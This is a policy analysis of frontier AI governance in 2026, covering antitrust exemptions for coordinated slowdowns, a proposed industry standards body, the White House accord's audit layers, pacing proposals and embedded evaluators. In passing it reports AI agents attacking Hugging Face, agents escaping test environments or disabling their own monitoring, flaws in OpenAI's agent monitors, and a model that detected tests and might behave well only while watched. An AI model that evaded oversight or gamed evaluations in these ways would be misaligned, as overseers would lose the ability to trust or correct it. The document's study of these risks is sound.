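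Antitrust specialists have reached a similar view. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether developers that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, and some suggested business review letters. One preferred direct regulation of AI. Another objected to letting agencies trade competition for safety at all, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and because advocates of other social goals would soon seek the same treatment. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or count their answers, so the panel is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

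### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed an exemption two months before Amodei's essay. On 13 July they submitted it as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese theft of American models. Its supporters include Google, the safety group Encode AI and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

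The July amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), covers the theft of models and their use by hostile countries. It also covers AI that could help create weapons, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control or improve itself in a way that makes those outcomes likely. It would create two exemptions that apply to all these risks.

| | Sharing for security | Coordinated delay |
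|---|---|---|
| What companies may do | Exchange information or help to find and reduce a listed risk | Exchange information or help to coordinate delays or limits on training, testing, release or use |
| Notice to the Attorney General | None | In writing and in advance, describing the risk and the proposed limit |
| Explicit exclusion of price fixing, market division and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Burden of proof if someone sues | On the companies | On the companies |

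The second exemption would permit something close to what Amodei later asked for. Companies would have to notify the Attorney General but would not need approval or have to wait for a reply. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that the companies had agreed to a delay.

The amendment contains safeguards. Companies must act for a security purpose, and no more than an "insubstantial" part of the exchange may serve any other. They must have internal controls on how they use what they receive. If a customer sued, the companies would have to prove they had met the conditions, so the exemption would not spare them a trial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement, and companies would lose their protection if the Attorney General determined that they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive.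 This would give an administration considerable power over companies it dislikes, which could make developers reluctant to rely on the exemption.

The proposal's prospects are uncertain. The Senate received the amendment but left it "on the table", so senators did not vote on it in July. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues still described the defence bill as a possible route for AI measures, but neither the amendment nor the separate bill had become law by then. If Congress doesn't pass them before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to start again.

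### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

The plaintiffs' case relies largely on public statements. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and leaders of the other three companies endorsed his proposals the same day. According to Scripps News, the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking for regulation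 or an exemption.

To win, the subscribers must prove that the companies agreed to carry out a slowdown, not just that they publicly agreed one would be good. Amodei's request for a waiver could help either side, because it shows that he knew joint limits might be illegal but also suggests that he thought the companies still needed permission. The subscribers must also show harm by comparing today's models with the ones they would otherwise have had. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack will complicate that comparison, because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop.

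The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator rather than a court decides a dispute. The plaintiffs opposed this in October, and the judge refused to separate the company, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling doesn't establish that the companies made an unlawful agreement.

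In a lawsuit with the opposite aim, four non-profit groups asked a California state court on 12 November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the groups are relying on California's unfair competition law, which covers much more than antitrust. A court order to stop would not raise the same problem as a private agreement, because the companies would have no choice.

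### Does the law deter useful cooperation?

Developers have said for years that legal uncertainty holds them back. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination. He argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage such coordination. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the Banks–Schiff approach for a similar reason. The Forum's members spent about a year preparing their agreement, partly to work out what legal protection they needed.

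A small legal risk can stop a company from sharing a warning, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a warning would save other developers and the public $100 million but bring the sender only $2 million in goodwill and future warnings. If the sender sees a 0.5% chance of losing a lawsuit and paying $600 million in triple damages, its expected loss is $3 million, so it stays silent. Limiting damages to the actual $200 million would reduce the expected loss to $1 million, and the company would share the warning. Guidance that convinced the company the risk was only 0.1% would also lead it to share, because its expected loss would fall to $600,000.

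These figures are invented, and the real chance of losing a case over a technical warning may be far lower. The Forum's members already share information about vulnerabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Woodward and Kanter have said publicly that the law leaves room for legitimate safety work. The law probably delays this kind of cooperation and adds legal expense more often than it stops anything important.

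Developers could provide better evidence by requesting a review letter for a specific exchange, such as sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests before release. If the department refused or took a year to reply, they would have a much stronger case for a new law. They could also say how many proposed exchanges their lawyers had blocked, without describing the contents.

The claim that competition law deters cooperation is much stronger for agreements on dates and training limits, which the law does deter and is meant to. Whether that is harmful depends on whether a joint slowdown would reduce the danger, and competition law is poorly equipped to judge that.

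### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

The carmakers' agreement shows that rivals will sometimes coordinate to avoid the cost of improving their products. AI developers could also profit from a slowdown, because they would spend less on training and could earn money from their existing models for longer before competitors made them obsolete. They might want more time for safety work and still welcome the savings, so a test of their motives would be unreliable.

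An exemption limited to technical warnings would do little to help a cartel. Knowing how to block a jailbreak doesn't help companies raise prices, and the Banks–Schiff amendment excludes price fixing and boycotts from this kind of sharing. The critics' concern applies much more strongly to the amendment's exemption for coordinated delay, which lacks the same explicit exclusions, allows agreements to stay secret, and lets the companies choose how long to wait. The senators could fix the first of these problems by adding the exclusions.

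The Defense Production Act provides a more closely supervised model that already exists in American law. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and the agreements last for a limited time. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

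A similar rule for AI could require approval before any delay begins, an end date and a public summary of the restriction. Smaller developers and customers could object, and an independent evaluator could check that members were using the time for safety work. Meeting these conditions would take time, so a short emergency pause might need provisional permission, which would lapse within weeks unless the government reviewed and approved it.

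## What standing body for frontier developers is being built?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents. They wanted the federal government to oversee it, but that part has stalled. Separately, the six companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors, although the accord doesn't define who may audit them.

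### From a public watchdog to a private one

The plan began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The federal government would supervise the body, and the industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

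The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", and its developer would give the body access up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that involve national security.

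Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace outdated tests regularly, perhaps every three months. Developers would share models voluntarily until the process had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

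Hassabis called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog and said it was time for a more "systematic" approach, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The government had already improvised twice that summer, over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The same article reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing and on an American-led body that could limit access to dangerous models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also praised Hassabis's idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

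Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, based on the same model. The new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has long supervised FINRA but would have to hire or borrow people who understand AI. The plan would also need a law to work as FINRA does, because a president probably couldn't make membership compulsory for AI developers by executive order alone.

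The companies then began to plan a body without the government. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost all further details come from unnamed sources in The Information's report of 24 September, who said the companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

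The authority would support the outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and decide what qualifications auditors need. It would also define what developers' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Its working group had not agreed whether the authority should test models itself.

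| | Hassabis's proposal | White House plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the details | His own essay | Press reports | Mostly unnamed sources |
| Members | Any developer whose model reaches the thresholds | Not public | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | From industry, if it follows FINRA | Not public |
| Powers | Sets tests, may later block a release and could coordinate a slowdown | Not public, but the SEC would supervise | Sets standards, with no known power to enforce them |
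| Access to models | Voluntary for up to 30 days before release, later compulsory | Not public | Mainly through outside evaluators, on unknown terms |
| A firm that refuses | Faces no penalty at first, but could later lose the US market | Not public | Faces no known penalty |
| Status in early December 2026 | Being adapted by the three companies | Apparently stalled | No sign of a launch |

A draft executive order on federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House had also told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before it got involved. That condition gives any large developer something close to a veto, and Meta has been ready to use it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues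 that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, is now chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Thresholds and queues

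Hassabis's thresholds would rise as AI improves, which could exempt models that are still dangerous. Suppose a model good enough to break into well-protected systems counts as frontier-class this year. If the threshold has risen by 2028, a new company could release an equally capable model without review. Defences might have improved by then, but the body would need to check this before raising a threshold. For the most serious dangers, a fixed threshold would be safer until there is evidence that the danger has passed.

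Hassabis would apply the rules to open-weight models from any country, but a deployment ban works best against a company that sells access to a model on its own servers. If a foreign developer publishes a model for anyone to download, American businesses might stop offering it, but a criminal could still run a copy.

The new body's tests would also overlap with the government's. Under the June executive order, agencies ask developers for up to 30 days' access before a model goes to trusted partners. Semafor expected the resulting review scheme to mirror tests already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). If a second body also took 30 days and waited for the government to finish, a developer could lose two months. The two could avoid this by testing at the same time and agreeing on what each would examine.

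Some members of the working group want the Standards Authority to run its own tests because they think the federal testing centre lacks the resources to test thoroughly. They are probably right about the lack of resources, given the centre's small budget. But the companies could also solve that problem by paying for more government testing, much as drug companies pay fees towards the review of new medicines. Congress would need to authorise the fees, and the centre would need protection from companies that threatened to stop paying.

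### Five design questions

Hassabis's proposal left many details open. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy identified five unresolved questions in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, which houses the federal testing centre.

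**Independence.** The three compare industry funding to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire their own conflicts of interest.

The comparison with rating agencies only partly fits a single standards body. A company that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, but a developer could not do this if there were only one body and everyone had to pay for it. The Standards Authority, as reported, would be more exposed than such a body because a member could leave.

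**National security.** A body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a prime target for spies. If it became too secretive, it could turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies without their usual protections. If it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. Developers could reduce the risk of theft by having evaluators test the models on the developers' own computers, though the findings would still need protection.

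**Legitimacy.** Nguyen and his co-authors doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would readily accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They also expect the public to distrust a body that studies only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Giving foreign governments board seats or a right to see results could help with the first problem. But a testing body that also studied inequality would need quite different experts, and it would probably do better to leave that subject to others.

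**Access and talent.** For each release, companies currently decide who may see the model under a confidentiality agreement. Even evaluators who work inside a developer do so on terms the developer has accepted. The three authors consider skilled testers the scarcest resource, because most now work for private companies.

The shortage would quickly become a practical problem. If six developers each released four frontier models a year and every review took 30 days, the body would have about two models under review at any time (6 × 4 × 30 ÷ 365). If each developer released a new version every month, it would have about six, and each would need people who understand hacking, biology and AI deception.

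The Standards Authority also has a small pool of experts to draw on. Those reportedly under consideration as scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR evaluates OpenAI's models, so the authority would need clear rules on when an adviser must step aside.

Benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. A certificate may also no longer describe a system after its developer changes it. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help with outdated tests but not with models that change after release, so the body would need a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new review.

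There is also no agreed way to turn a test result into a decision. A body might find that a model helps a novice complete 40% of the steps needed to make a weapon, and its members could still disagree about whether to delay release, add safeguards or do nothing. Members would find it much easier to agree on the response before a particular company's model was at stake.

### Separating three jobs

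Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would give three jobs to organisations with separate structures and separate money:

1. *Specifications* define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for this work.
2. *Infrastructure* is the shared equipment and software for running tests. AI companies could fund it through an engineering group such as MLCommons, and every evaluator could use it.
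3. *Evaluation* means testing a particular model and reporting the result.

Funding shared testing software is a better answer to the funding problem than adding independent directors to the board, because a company that pays for software has much less influence over the result than one that pays the people who decide what counts as a pass. Sharing the software should also save money, although evaluators would still need some tests of their own in case it had a fault.

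Hassabis's body would both write the tests and help to run them, and it would get most of its money from the industry. The Standards Authority might do the same, since its founders want it to write standards and are considering whether it should test models too. Keeping it out of testing would follow part of the advice, but the founders would still be setting the standards themselves, the job that the three authors most wanted to protect from industry money.

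The plan's weak point is that it needs a neutral source of money. Taxpayers and foundations are the obvious sources, but the federal testing centre's small budget suggests that Congress may not be generous. A compulsory levy on developers might be an acceptable compromise if a public authority collected it and the companies had no say in how the standards body spent it. Nguyen and his co-authors would presumably object, since they don't want any AI company's money to influence the specifications.

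### Would the largest developers write rules for everyone else?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, made a similar complaint about the White House accord, arguing that the signatories had described controls they already had. It said that if Congress turned the accord into law, smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build the same controls from scratch.

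Hassabis had anticipated some of this. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the thresholds, anyone could become a "frontier lab" by building a good enough model, and open-source developers would be represented on the board. The exemption deals with the smallest developers fairly well, since a student project wouldn't need a 30-day review.

It does much less for a company like Cohere or Mistral, which may be large enough to build a frontier model but has far less money than Google. Such a company would face the full process as soon as it began to catch up, and its biggest competitors would have helped design the tests. Seats on the board might not change that, because Hassabis did not say how many open-source developers would have or whether they could block a decision.

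Critics of the accord also have to explain why the companies accepted such a weak document if they wanted to keep competitors out. Strict rules would have been a more effective barrier, and several signatories had been asking for binding federal rules. President Trump opposes new safety rules, so the simplest explanation is that the companies signed what he was willing to offer. The fear about later laws may still be reasonable, but this is a reason to judge those laws when somebody writes them.

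The three companies could answer much of the criticism before they launch the Standards Authority. They could open its working group to smaller developers, publish draft standards for comment and leave final approval of the standards to people who don't work for its members. Gomez's criticism would be much weaker if Cohere had taken part.

### The four layers of the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a shorter and looser arrangement. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company should have:

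1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the model to enter systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

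If an AI agent leaves its test environment without permission, the first layer should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should discover that the alarm is broken, and the auditor should notice if the team has missed it. The board committee can then order the managers to repair the alarm. This arrangement is useful because each layer can catch a failure in the one before, and it resembles how large companies check their financial accounts.

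But the four layers depend on one another. The board committee can't act on a problem that never appears in its reports, and an auditor may miss a risk that the company has left out of the contract. All four also ultimately answer to the company, so they offer little protection if its directors decide to accept a danger to the public.

The accord is 308 words long and has no penalties, as AI Central points out. It relies on the word "should" and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

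The original text also had no deadlines. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced some deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and stop unexpected access to other systems | "Agreed" |
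| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance | "Will aim to" |

These dates cast some doubt on the claim that every signatory already had all four layers. A company with a working internal team and an outside auditor would not need until the end of the year to arrange them. The accord will have achieved something if even one company has to create a layer it lacked. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require an outside check.

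Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess, so some auditors may sign contracts without knowing what to measure the controls against. The board committees could also meet in January before the auditors have had time to find anything, so the committees' first reviews may rest mostly on what the companies' own staff tell them.

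A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps displeasure from the White House. If it falsely claims to have complied, the Federal Trade Commission could also act against it for deceiving consumers. On the same day as the meeting, the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors on judging companies' AI compliance programmes. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises monitoring and independent testing. The guidance isn't part of the accord, but it may give companies another reason to take their audits seriously.

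### Six companies, six auditors

If each signatory hires its own auditor, the public could get six reports that nobody can compare. One auditor might examine 50 controls and find that five don't work, while another examines ten and finds that two don't. The second company would report fewer failures even though its controls failed at twice the rate.

Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may audit a developer, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's safety controls and then be asked to judge them. A company could also leave its most serious risks out of the contract and receive a favourable report on the rest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and outside checks on the quality of audits. Her company sells AI audits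 and could benefit from such rules, but she is right that the definitions are missing.

Under the accord, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditors resemble the old credit-rating agencies more closely than a single standards body would. A thorough auditor costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing, so it may lose the contract to a less careful one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market for audits would protect careful firms from being undercut.

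Using several auditors with different methods can help, but only if more than one examines the same company. With one auditor per company, nobody catches what that auditor misses, however different the six methods are. If the auditors swapped companies the next year, each company would get a second check without paying for more audits. However, each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works, and strict rules against sharing secrets with a competitor.

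The six companies have made the same promise, but their audits aren't yet coordinated because they haven't agreed to share what their auditors find, divide any work or use a common method. They could make a modest start at their regular meetings by agreeing on a list of controls that every auditor must examine, a common way of counting failures and a yearly exchange of anonymous findings. If one company's auditor discovered that agents could switch off their own monitoring, the other five companies could then check for the same fault.

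The Standards Authority could fill some of the accord's gaps, since its founders want it to set qualifications for auditors and certify them. But the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the authority may not exist by then. Only three of the accord's six signatories are known to be planning it. Meta signed the accord but opposes common standards, so it could hire an auditor the authority would not have approved and still keep its promise to the White House.

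## Can rival developers agree to slow down together?

Frontier developers have not yet agreed to slow down together, although the leaders of several say the industry should. They call this *pacing*, which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. Two researchers suggested a narrower arrangement in 2023.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that every developer should pause when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That developer would stop some of its research and tell the others, which would stop related work. They would study the capability, add safeguards and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, each hard to enforce for a different reason.

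| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never hear about the failed test |
| Agreement between developers | Its promise to the others | A member can leave, or choose easier tests |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models, and members agree to pause if any model fails | Members can stop using the auditor |
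| Legal requirement | The law | A legislature has to pass it, and foreign developers may be beyond its reach |

In all four versions, the pause starts only if a model fails a test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so a model like it might behave well until the test was over. A company that reported a failure would also delay its own release, which gives it a reason not to search thoroughly for failures.

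### Three proposals from 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign, since they didn't have to specify what pace would be too fast.

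Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
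2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

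On 30 November he asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the third proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits tied partly to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually give its logarithm:

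log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in a test passage, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores. The percentages below are those scores converted to a typical probability (a geometric average) for the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

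| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. He expects more abilities to appear in the next range of scores and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Under his plan, developers would stop at a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so this limit could take effect before anyone found out what the model could do. A coordinated pause would come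 only afterwards.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry limits on AI but did not name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

### Training runs, internal use and capability

Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing which training runs are under way. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares this with arms control. The SALT agreements, which Amodei offers as a model, capped missiles, and satellites could count them. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the companies, or at least see their computing records.

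A waiting period is even harder to check, because it restricts what a company does with a finished model. An inspector would need to know when training ended and then track what staff and agents used the model for. Anthropic's voluntary version exempts safety research, so somebody also has to decide which research counts as safety research. A better method for finding a model's mistakes, for example, could serve both safety and capabilities.

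Companies themselves struggle to measure how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how its own models were being used. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey, which had a small sample and imprecise questions, provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Capability is no easier to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the answer depended heavily on how METR chose to analyse the results. Perplexity is more exact, but two developers' scores may not be comparable if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, where lower is better, for a total of 200. Another divides it into 200 tokens and scores 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. The second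 model predicts the passage better despite its worse score per token. Dividing each total by the number of characters makes the scores comparable.

The choice of text is a bigger obstacle to a common test. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's published trend uses a snapshot of its own code. Other companies therefore can't repeat the test. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on and an independent body to keep that text secret.

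Perplexity also measures only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them, including step-by-step reasoning, came from later training. A limit set just past GPT-4's score would hardly have slowed that progress. Even so, one METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because developers keep getting better results from the same amount of it.

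Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside it. That is sensible, but the companies have not agreed on the first measurement, and each extra one gives them something else to negotiate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have started work, building on earlier outside reviews. These include METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The table compares three arrangements inside the companies, using details from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

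| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October | Agreed 16 November, for four months |
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six |
| Limits on access | Escorts on site, and devices that could not leave the building | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Access to selected models and records |
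| What they may publish | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI removed | Findings on risks, with narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public | Two reports, with an account of how any redactions affect the conclusions |

In the July pilot, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

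With good access, evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped a particular training run or kept a new model out of capability research for the promised number of days. They could also report an incident the company would rather keep quiet. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to tell each company whether the other is keeping a promise, if both contracts allow it.

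Outside reviewers could not confirm that a model is safe, nor could they vouch for records they had not seen or companies that had not given them access. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. It can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers at least know where to be suspicious. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to provide employee-like access.

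The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic has appointed Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators wrote an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

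Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. Nuclear plants heed INPO's warnings for the same reason.

### Pausing alone

Companies have already slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused some training in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

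Anthropic then delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models. No incident prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is little evidence of the eventual cost.

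These decisions show that a developer can pause for a few weeks to repair its own safeguards without its rivals' agreement. They are much weaker evidence that a company would give up its lead for a year. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) observes that Anthropic, like its competitors, kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's first essay.

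Under their written policies, Anthropic's and OpenAI's caution depends partly on what other developers do. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in 2025, under which it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

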